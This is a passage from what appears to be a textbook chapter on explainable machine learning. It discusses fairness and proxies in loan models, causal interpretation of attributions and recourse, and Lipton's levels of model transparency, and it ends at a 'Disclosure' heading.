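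Equal outcomes can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of men because they have missed payments and 30% of women because they are married. Men and women are approved at the same rate but judged by different criteria. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls this procedural bias and points out that a model can meet every standard criterion for outcomes and still have it. Explanations can help detect this bias when approval rates don't reveal it.

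Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurring claims about how explanations benefit fairness. The broadest is that explanations help achieve fairness in general. The others are that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it, judge whether a model is fair, feel more fairly treated, and adjust a model to their own idea of fairness. Deck and colleagues consider many of these claims vague, or unsupported by any argument about why the chosen kind of fairness matters. They add that anyone with the classification rates can check fairness of outcomes without an explanation.

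### Years at address as a proxy

Neither loan model uses ethnicity or nationality, so both satisfy fairness through unawareness. But people who migrated recently can't have lived at their address for long, so years at address is a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected attribute.

Suppose recent migrants have been at their address for two years and settled residents for eight. Everyone has an income of 4 (40,000), and 30% of each group have one missed payment:

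| Applicant | Score under L | Score under N |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant, no missed payment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Migrant, one missed payment | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Settled resident, no missed payment | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Settled resident, one missed payment | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In L, the disadvantage is easy to read from the weight of 0.1 on years at address. Every migrant loses 0.6 points for having six fewer years, and so needs 15,000 more income to get the same score. In N, years at address has the same gradient of 0.1 for all four applicants, but this gradient doesn't show the full effect, part of which comes from the interaction with missed payments. A migrant with a missed payment scores 1.6 points less than a settled resident with the same record, a gap equivalent to 40,000 of income.

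How many people the weight in L affects still depends on how many are close to the threshold. At this income, L approves 70% of both groups, while N approves 70% of migrants and all settled residents. If everyone's income were 3, L would approve no migrants and 70% of settled residents, even though the weight would still be 0.1.

A model can also treat two groups differently while giving them similar scores. If the migrants earned 15,000 more, L would give both groups the same scores, but years at address would still count against the migrants. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a definition of equal treatment that would detect this, because it accounts for how all the inputs relate to the protected attribute.

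### Low importance despite unequal outcomes

A model can be unfair even if it gives a protected attribute little or no weight. *FairLint-DL* (2026) gives an example from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income. Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010 in a neural network, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction only 56% as often as the other. *FairLint-DL* suggests that race had an indirect influence through correlated inputs. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, since actual incomes in the data may also differ by race, but it does show that low importance doesn't guarantee equal outcomes.

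Deck and colleagues found articles that infer a model is fair because a protected attribute has low importance. They object that low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for fair outcomes. It isn't sufficient because other inputs can act as proxies for the attribute, and it isn't necessary because a model may need the attribute to equalise approval rates when groups differ in their inputs.

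Using attributions to look for proxies is also unreliable. Caraker and colleagues consider a proxy, such as a postcode, that is strongly correlated with a legitimate input of similar importance, such as income. They prove that a SHAP audit of a single trained model flags such a proxy about half the time, because the two inputs can swap ranks after retraining. The audit can still describe that model correctly, but its result may not hold for the next version.

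### Weights that correct other inputs

A non-zero weight on a protected attribute doesn't prove unfairness, because the attribute may correct another input, as a suppressor variable does. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from standardised tests. Students with more money can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score can mean different things in different groups.

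Suppose paid training adds 50 points to a student's score, and everyone in one group gets it but nobody in the other does. Two equally able students, one from each group, then score 650 and 600. A model that adds 50 points for members of the second group gives both students the same prediction, while a model that ignores group membership favours the student who had training. Some of the methods in the survey drop a protected attribute whenever LIME shows that a model relies on it. In this example, dropping group membership would restore the advantage of students who paid for training.

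The correction works less well if only most of the first group had training, because it then puts the group's untrained members at a disadvantage. So whether the weight is fair depends on facts about the students that nobody can read from the model. The law may also forbid using the attribute, whatever the purpose.

A credit-scoring model shows how little one can conclude from a visible weight. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model with whole-number weights to predict credit card defaults. It predicts a default if a customer has more than 10 points. Late payments in two particular months add 5 points each, and being a woman adds 2. With only those two late payments, a man has 10 points and is not predicted to default, while a woman has 12 and is.

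This model visibly treats women differently, but sex changes the prediction only in borderline cases. Overall, the model predicts default for women 4.6 percentage points more often than for men, a difference calculated by counting predictions in the data, not from the weights. We also can't tell from the weights whether the 2 points for sex correct for something else.

### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem

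Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can make it both less accurate and less equitable, even though faults are easier to see in a simple model.

They consider a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D, and f(x) is the true value of an applicant with features x. The theorem makes three assumptions:

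- Once all the features are known, group membership makes no difference to an applicant's value.
- The higher the value of a combination of features, the more common it is in A relative to D. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of the population with those features and that group.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants don't have the same average value by coincidence.

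A simple model, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features. Each cell's score is the average value of the people in it, and at least one cell must mix people of different values. *Efficiency* is the average value of those admitted, and *equity* is the share of them who come from D. The theorem is that for every simple model there is another model that is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

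One of their examples is a college that stops reading admission essays. To put numbers on it, suppose A and D have 100 applicants each, 60 applicants in A and 30 in D have strong essays, and only the essay matters. The college has 100 places:

| Rule | Strong essays among those admitted | Admitted from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and choose at random | 45 | 50 |
| Admit strong essays from D first, then choose at random | 55 | 59 |
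| Ignore essays and admit everyone in A | 60 | 0 |
| Admit strong essays first, whatever the group | 90 | 36 |

Ignoring essays hurts the 30 strong writers in D, who have no way to stand out. Moving them to the front improves both efficiency and equity. The general proof uses the same idea, separating either high-value applicants in D or low-value applicants in A from the rest of their cell.

In a second theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any simplification that ignores group membership creates an incentive to discriminate. If the college reads every essay, it gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it stops reading them, group membership helps predict who writes well, and admitting only A raises the number of strong writers from 45 to 60. They compare this to laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Agan and Starr found in a field experiment that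 racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

Group membership can be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose applicants are suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications, and 90% of group A and 10% of group D have each qualification. If an employer can check only one fact about each applicant and hires half of them, 97% of hires are suitable when the employer chooses group A, compared with 91% when it chooses people with a particular qualification.

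### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that a more complex model will be fairer. In the table, reading everyone's essay doubles the number of strong writers but lowers D's share from 50 to 36. The rule that improves both measures puts only D's strong writers first, so it uses group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this partly because the groups might be neighbourhoods or types of school, which colleges may take into account. A lender barred from using ethnicity couldn't adopt such a rule for ethnic groups.

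The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, because they can give every combination of features its own score instead of grouping people into cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar result holds for them. The second assumption also requires more than D having a lower average value than A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which D's average is lower, but a simple model can't be improved on both measures.

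Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reaches the same conclusion without the second assumption. Agarwal counts errors, giving more weight to those that hurt D, instead of using D's share of admissions. This answers the objection that the original result depends on an unusually strict kind of disadvantage. But the improved model again moves some members of D ahead of otherwise identical members of A.

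Experimental results are mixed. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, reports that one study that varied the number of inputs found a complicated trade-off that depended on the data. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) found no significant difference in fairness between interpretable and non-interpretable versions of its models, with one exception.

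Developers often have considerable room to choose a fairer model. Langlade and colleagues searched models of nearly equal accuracy for those most and least favourable to a protected group. Among models within 1% of the best training accuracy, some strongly favoured the group and others clearly disadvantaged it. Limiting the size of the models narrowed this range and sometimes hurt particular groups. A developer who looks only at accuracy may miss a fairer model that is almost as accurate.

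Evidence from lending suggests that supervising a complex model can work better than requiring a simple one. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained boosted trees with over 500 inputs on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Requiring a simple linear model with a few inputs reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

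They then let the lender keep a complex model, but restricted what a short linear summary of it could look like. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary used the inputs that best described the model's average behaviour, and almost to zero when it used the inputs most closely related to differences between the groups. An explanation aimed at a specific concern worked better than a general one. A regulator who knows the approval rates could also limit the gap directly.

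### Explanations that make a model look fair

Explanations can make an unfair model look fair. Deck and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers produced harmless-looking explanations for discriminatory models. In one, the importance of a protected attribute went down while outcomes became less fair. An organisation may not need to falsify anything, because it can often choose among several models, methods or baselines and publish the most favourable result. One experiment in the survey found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to reveal an unfair decision.

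An applicant can't easily notice this. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't tell whether it is true. An auditor who can run the model on cases they choose, and has the outcomes for each group, relies much less on the organisation's account.

Misleading explanations can also arise by accident. Ferry and colleagues report that an explanation may make a fair model appear to rely on a protected attribute when it does not. Explanations can also be less faithful for minority groups, or harder for them to act on. For example, under N, a migrant with an income of 4, two years at the address and one missed payment would need to stay three more years to get a loan. Someone with the same income and payment record but four years at the address would need to stay only one more year.

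### Whether people notice unfair decisions

Explanations can make people feel more fairly treated without making the decisions fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people considered decisions fairer if they received clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had decided. In another study, which Deck and colleagues cite, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. People also tend to judge a decision by whether the outcome favors them.

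Some explanations lower perceived fairness when they help people understand a biased distribution. Deck and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for *appropriate* perceptions, so that people consider a system fair only if it is. They found little evidence that current methods help people correct unfair decisions. LIME and SHAP mainly indicate whether a model uses a protected attribute, which is a poor guide to when someone should overrule the model.

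A recent experiment seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions, using profiles in which criminal histories were balanced across race and sex. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers measured the absolute difference in each person's accuracy between groups. The last column below shows roughly what difference to expect from someone who ignores race and sex and is right 60% of the time, which was about the average accuracy in all three conditions.

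| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The gaps shrank significantly, but chance differences also shrink when people make more decisions, which could explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the unequal numbers would have no significant effect, but the calculation suggests otherwise. The advice and the charts were also simulated, with the advice right only half the time, so the experiment couldn't test whether a chart helps people recognise a real model's biased advice.

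### Checking the loan model for discrimination

An auditor who suspects N of discriminating against migrants should begin by comparing approval rates, which are 70% and 100% in the example. No attribution can replace this comparison, but explanations are useful for finding where the gap comes from.

A plot of each input's effect by group would quickly show the cause. A missed payment lowers the score by 1.0 for migrants but does not change it for settled residents. An average over all applicants would hide this difference.

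The auditor can then test the suspected proxy by giving migrants the settled residents' eight years and running the model again. The 30% with a missed payment now get the loan. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) separates proxies from legitimate qualifications, then uses this kind of test on job applications. In its evaluation, attribution size alone did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) similarly compares the reasons for one person's result with the equivalent reasons for someone in another group.

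These tests show that years at address causes the gap in approvals, but not whether the lender is entitled to use that feature. That depends partly on whether moving house affects repayment or is merely associated with it, which is a question about causal paths outside the model. It also depends on whether the reasons for frequent moves are unjust. Deck and colleagues warn that methods for tracing such paths rely on strong assumptions about both questions.

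Outcome statistics also have gaps. The lender can compare groups only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, and it may not record this. It can calculate approval rates and the share of approved borrowers who repay. But it has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can only estimate whether it gives equal opportunity to everyone who would repay.

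## Causality and the difference between changing an output and changing the world

Under model N, one more year at the same address would get the refused applicant a loan. Running N can't show whether the extra year would also make the applicant more likely to repay, because that depends on how people behave.

*CAS* (2026) writes the two quantities side by side. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain

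f(x) − f_base

which is the model's prediction for a case minus a reference prediction. A person who wants to change the real outcome Y needs to know

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

which is the expected difference in Y between taking action a₁ and taking action a₀, for people with inputs x. An input can be important for one of these quantities and irrelevant to the other. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how long they studied. The grades are useful for this, but if the teacher adds a few points to a grade, the student won't have studied any longer.

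Questions about a model are causal too, but they are easier to answer because an analyst can experiment on the model. These experiments are essential for understanding a neural network's internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers can often read a concept off a network's activity even when the network doesn't use it. They have to alter that activity and see whether the output changes to find out whether the network uses the concept.

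### Causal diagrams and confounding

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose job security affects both how long people stay at an address and whether they repay, while staying has no effect of its own:

years at address ← job security → repayment

Job security is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables go together. Suppose also that half of all borrowers have secure jobs:

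| Job | Have stayed five years or more | Repay |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 80% | 90% |
| Insecure | 20% | 60% |

Among people who have stayed at their address, 80% have secure jobs, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% repay. Among the others, only 66% do. A lender that doesn't know whose job is secure can therefore predict repayment better by using years at address, even though persuading people to stay would not make them more likely to repay.

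An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which removes all the arrows into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). If everyone had to stay for five years, half of them would still have secure jobs, and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% would repay. The result is the same if everyone has to move. The general formula, when job security is the only confounder, is

P(repay | do(stay)) = Σ P(repay | stay, job) × P(job)

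where the sum runs over the two kinds of job. A prediction weights each kind by its share among people who stayed, and the formula weights it by its share among all borrowers.

But the same table could also come from a different world, in which a stable address helps people find secure jobs:

years at address → job security → repayment

Job security is now a *mediator*, a step between cause and effect, and staying raises the repayment rate from 66% to 84%. The data are identical in both worlds, so no method can determine from the data alone whether the effect of staying is 18 percentage points or zero. That requires knowing or assuming whether staying affects job security or job security affects staying.

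### The Table 2 fallacy

Even if one coefficient of a regression measures a causal effect correctly, the others may not. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named this mistake after the table in which medical papers usually list all the coefficients of a regression together. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. The diagram is

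age → smoking → HIV → stroke

with further arrows from age to HIV, from age to stroke, and from smoking to stroke. Age and smoking are confounders, so the researchers include them in a logistic regression:

log odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age

If the model is correct, b₁ is the total effect of HIV. But b₂ leaves out the part of smoking's effect that passes through HIV, because the regression holds HIV fixed. Similarly, b₃ leaves out the part of age's effect that passes through smoking or HIV. Many readers would interpret all three coefficients as total effects.

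The coefficients can differ even more if an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke:

| Coefficient | Without the unmeasured factor | With the unmeasured factor |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect | Biased by the unmeasured factor |
| Age | Direct effect | Biased because the regression holds smoking fixed |

The age coefficient is biased because smoking is a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, here age and the unmeasured factor. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. Glucose was a collider in the earlier example of breakfast and diabetes. The researchers can't drop smoking from the model because they need it to measure the effect of HIV.

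Interactions can mislead in the same way. HIV may raise stroke risk more among smokers only because smokers more often have the unmeasured factor. In that case, quitting smoking would not change HIV's effect on a person's stroke risk, even though the regression shows a real difference between smokers and nonsmokers. The same caution applies to interactions that a neural network or tree ensemble finds.

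*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a page on DAGitty's causal-diagram website, concludes that people can usually read at most one coefficient of a regression as a total effect. Each further effect needs its own regression. The one for smoking would leave out HIV and include the unmeasured factor, which someone would first have to measure. We therefore can't read every weight in a linear model as the effect of changing its variable.

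### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

To compute one point of a partial dependence plot, an analyst gives every case in the data the same value x for the plotted input, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, other inputs of case i)

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this has the same form as the formula for interventions above. The plot therefore shows the input's average causal effect on the real outcome if three conditions hold:

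- The model estimates the average outcome well.
- None of the other inputs is a consequence of the plotted one.
- The other inputs block every *back-door path*, meaning every path between the plotted input and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the input.

In the loan example, the plot for years at address is flat at 75% when the model also uses job security, and rises from 66% to 84% when it doesn't. Each plot describes its model correctly, but only one gives the true effect of years at address. It is the flat plot if job security is a confounder, because the model without job security leaves the back-door path open. It is the rising plot if job security is a mediator, because the other model includes a consequence of staying at the address.

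Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Plots from three nonlinear models suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. A linear model could not have shown this threshold. Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution doesn't affect the other inputs, including the share of poorer residents. This is questionable, since richer people may leave polluted areas. They acknowledge that the assumption is their own judgment and that the drop may come from remaining confounding.

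### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who compute Shapley values disagree about whether to fill in absent inputs independently of the present ones (the interventional version) or with values that are realistic given the present ones (the conditional version). SHAP was originally defined with conditional values, with interventional ones used as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional values.

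Their example has two inputs that are always equal to each other and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the case (1, 1), the model predicts 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

With the conditional version, if x₂ enters before x₁, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1 and raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. If x₂ enters after x₁, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25, even though the model doesn't use it. With the interventional version, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is zero.

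Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional version by separating a person's real features from the values someone enters into the model. Entering a different number of years at an address doesn't make anyone move, so it doesn't change the other inputs. An analyst can therefore calculate its effect on the output without knowing what causes what in the world. The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention is on the model's inputs. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out that the calculation matches an intervention in the world only if none of the features causes another.

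*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which sets features in the world and lets the consequences follow. The result then depends on the causal diagram:

| Version | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to Janzing and colleagues that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a refused borrower, they recommend interventional values, which are true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then replaced hypothetical applicants' inputs with average values one at a time, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when interventional values determined the order. This result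 is almost guaranteed, because replacing an input of a linear model with its average changes the score by exactly that input's interventional Shapley value. The test also measured only predicted risk, so it can't show that anyone would become more likely to repay.

For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer conditional values, which are true to the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a linear model that sets most weights to zero. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, which may be the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them found more of the 40 true causes. Interventional values did better at this task, however, when the model was trained with a different method, which spreads weight over correlated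 genes. Neither kind of value shows whether a gene affects the response or merely accompanies it, so the ranking is only a list of candidates for experiments.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional values to detect when a model relies on a protected attribute that isn't among its inputs, though they note that simply checking correlations would work too.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones depend on the model's output for impossible cases. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts found clearest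 treats all absent inputs as independent, although it creates even more impossible cases.

### Recourse in a causal model

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant which inputs would have led to approval, but not what to do to get there. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why this matters with a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

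An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The obvious counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The effect of a raise to $85,000 then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Work out U for this applicant: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
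2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Salary has a weight of 1 in the bank's formula, but each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total once savings have risen in response.

Ignoring such links can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, the advice drawn from a model is to grow rice at a higher altitude, all else being equal. But higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

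Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on a German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old, the ordinary counterfactual recommendation was to wait six years. The causal recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures depend on how the researchers measured effort, the causal diagram they assumed, and the linear equations they fitted to the data.

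Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the full causal model is rarely known. It must contain every relevant arrow and an equation for each variable, and their method also requires that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. They add that ordinary counterfactuals also rest on causal assumptions. Anyone who treats them as advice assumes that changing one input doesn't change the others.

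### Acceptance and improvement

This kind of recourse aims only at changing the model's output. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable change in what the model is meant to predict. In their example, a hospital admits visitors if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Vaccination lowers the risk of having Covid, while cough drops can lead to acceptance by hiding a symptom without curing the infection.

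Their method looks for the cheapest action that leads to improvement with at least a chosen probability γ. It considers only actions on causes of the real outcome. If there are no hidden confounders, such actions don't change how the outcome depends on the inputs, so an accurate model stays accurate on average after people act. This gives a guarantee of acceptance as well. Suppose the model accepts everyone whose predicted probability is above t. The average prediction after the action is γ, and predictions are at most 1 for those accepted and t for those refused. The share accepted must therefore be at least

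(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted.

König and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi's causal recourse on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In the three datasets where people could benefit from gaming the model, the other two methods led to almost no improvement. Their only recommendation to applicants for programming jobs was to polish a profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for instance by adding contributions. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience. This took more effort, but its results also held when a different, equally accurate model made the decision, while those of the other methods often didn't. The researchers gave all the methods correct causal knowledge, which a real employer would seldom have.

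If job security makes borrowers repay, advising an applicant to stay at the same address for one more year has the same fault as recommending cough drops. The lender must either approve someone who is no more likely to repay or risk breaking its promise when it retrains the model. The applicant may still prefer the easier route, and anyone who wants to contest the rule needs to know that N uses years at address, whether or not those years affect repayment.

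### Nonlinear models that adjust for confounders

A causal estimate can use nonlinear models without becoming hard to read. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, describe *double machine learning*, which uses flexible models for the confounders and reports the effect of interest as one number. In its simplest form, it estimates the effect of a variable D, such as years at address, on an outcome Y, such as repayment, given confounders X:

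1. Train one model to predict Y from X, and another to predict D from X.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, which leaves the parts of Y and D that the confounders don't explain.
3. Fit a straight line through these leftovers. Its slope, θ, is the estimated effect.

In symbols, with ℓ and m for the two trained models,

θ = Σ (Dᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − ℓ(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Dᵢ − m(Xᵢ))²

The models may be random forests or neural networks. Analysts train them on one part of the data and calculate the leftovers on another, so that the models can't fit chance patterns in the cases they correct. The formula is also designed so that small errors in either model have little effect on θ.

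Adjusting for a confounder may require a flexible model when its effect is nonlinear. Suppose borrowers aged 30 and 70 have lived at their address for two years on average and 60% of them repay, while 50-year-olds have lived at theirs for eight years on average and 90% repay. With equal numbers at each age, the best-fitting straight line against age is flat for both years at address and repayment, so a linear adjustment for age removes none of the confounding. The adjusted estimate could still attribute up to five percentage points of repayment to each year at an address, even if age explains the whole difference. A random forest can learn that both variables rise and then fall with age, and remove that pattern.

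An analyst can interpret θ without explaining the forest, but still has to choose X, which must include the confounders and leave out consequences of D. Even a very flexible model cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder. If the effect varies between people, a single number also does not show that variation.

### Searching for causes automatically

Recent methods try to provide causal explanations without asking the user for a diagram. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network called FADO on artificial datasets whose causes they knew. Given a new table of data, FADO estimates for every input

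E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

where +1 and −1 mean one standard deviation above and below the input's average. The table shows how closely several methods' results correlated with the true effects in new artificial datasets with five inputs. PC is an established algorithm that infers a causal diagram from data.

| Method | Linear, normally distributed noise | Nonlinear (polynomial) | Hidden confounder |
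|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Double machine learning, once per input | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Double machine learning probably did poorly because it was run for each input in turn with all the others treated as confounders, which repeats the Table 2 fallacy. FADO had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same kinds of artificial process, but it did worse with normally distributed noise and hidden confounders, where several causal diagrams can fit the same data. In those cases, it averages over the possibilities, weighted by how common they were in training.

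FADO also made a serious mistake on real data. Flaxman and colleagues took a marketing experiment that had randomly assigned customers to receive an email, and added a noisy copy of the outcome as a column. Changing this copy could not affect the outcome, but FADO gave it a large effect, and SHAP ranked it first. FADO also put the effect of the email at about zero, below the experiment's estimate. On 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, but this is an easier test because random assignment removes confounding. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking causes, not for measuring the size of their effects.

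Other methods build causal structure into attributions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses PC to learn a diagram from the data and adjusts the scores to fit it. PC's weak results in the table are a reason to check such a diagram against expert knowledge. In a test on artificial data, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports nearly perfect agreement with the true effects of inputs that are not caused by other inputs, while ordinary Integrated Gradients did considerably worse. The paper also applies the method to two biological datasets, where exact effects are not available for comparison.

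Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, goes further and argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering the field's main questions, and that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect it. The argument is convincing for questions about the world, such as why most successful applicants are men, but weaker for questions about a trained model, because anyone with access to the model already has its mechanism. Karimi also defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the definition already assumes much of the conclusion.

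For scientists, a disagreement between causal and predictive explanations can be useful. Suppose one gene affects a disease only by activating a second gene. A model given data on both can predict the disease from the second alone, so SHAP may give the first almost no importance, even though blocking the first would prevent the disease. A biologist who looked only at the SHAP ranking might never test the first gene. Flaxman and colleagues found the same disagreement in a simulation, where FADO detected the effect of the earlier cause and SHAP gave it a low score.

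## Transparency and whether a person can follow how a model works

An auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong with a lender's model may want to follow its whole calculation, from an applicant's inputs to the score. A person can do this for model L with three multiplications and a few additions, but would need thousands of years to do it for the largest neural networks.

Linear models are known for being easy to follow, but some are too large for that or use inputs that mean nothing to a reader. Even a very small one may not help its users much. In experiments, people who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of its predictions and were sometimes worse at correcting its large mistakes.

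### Lipton's three levels

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every step from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that every part of the model, including its inputs, has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example whether it will settle on a single solution on new data.

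| Model | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 inputs | Yes | Yes, if the inputs have plain meanings | Yes |
| Linear, 10,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs have plain meanings | Yes |
| Additive, 10 inputs | Roughly, from plots of the curves | Yes, one curve at a time | Depends on how the curves are trained |
| Large neural network | No | Often for the inputs, seldom for the internal units | No |

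At five seconds per input, a person would need about 14 hours to compute one score of the linear model with 10,000 inputs. But some large models take little work per prediction. A balanced decision tree with a thousand endpoints needs only about ten questions per case, so someone can check a single prediction without grasping the whole tree. Lipton suggests treating the ability to work through one prediction and the ability to grasp the whole model as two kinds of simulatability.

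In an additive model, a person can read one height off each curve and add up the heights. If each curve is a neural network, this only approximates the calculation, but each curve still has its own meaning. The 10,000 inputs of a linear model can also have plain meanings, for instance if each counts a different word in an email. The inputs lose these meanings if engineers replace the counts with complicated combinations of them.

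Linear models are clearly ahead only on algorithmic transparency. In linear regression, the training error forms a bowl when plotted against the weights, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the same lowest point wherever it starts. A formula gives that point directly:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of training inputs and y is the list of targets. If one input exactly duplicates another, many sets of weights fit equally well and the formula fails. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights restores a single best solution.

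A neural network's error, as a function of its weights, has many low points. Swapping two units in a layer along with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent arrangements. Other low points give different predictions, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. Lipton notes that developers can't guarantee that training will work on a new problem.

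A lender that retrains its model every month therefore has an assurance with a linear model that it doesn't have with a network, but only about the fit to the training data. In the pneumonia project, logistic regression learned that asthma lowers the risk of death because its training worked as intended.

### Disclosure

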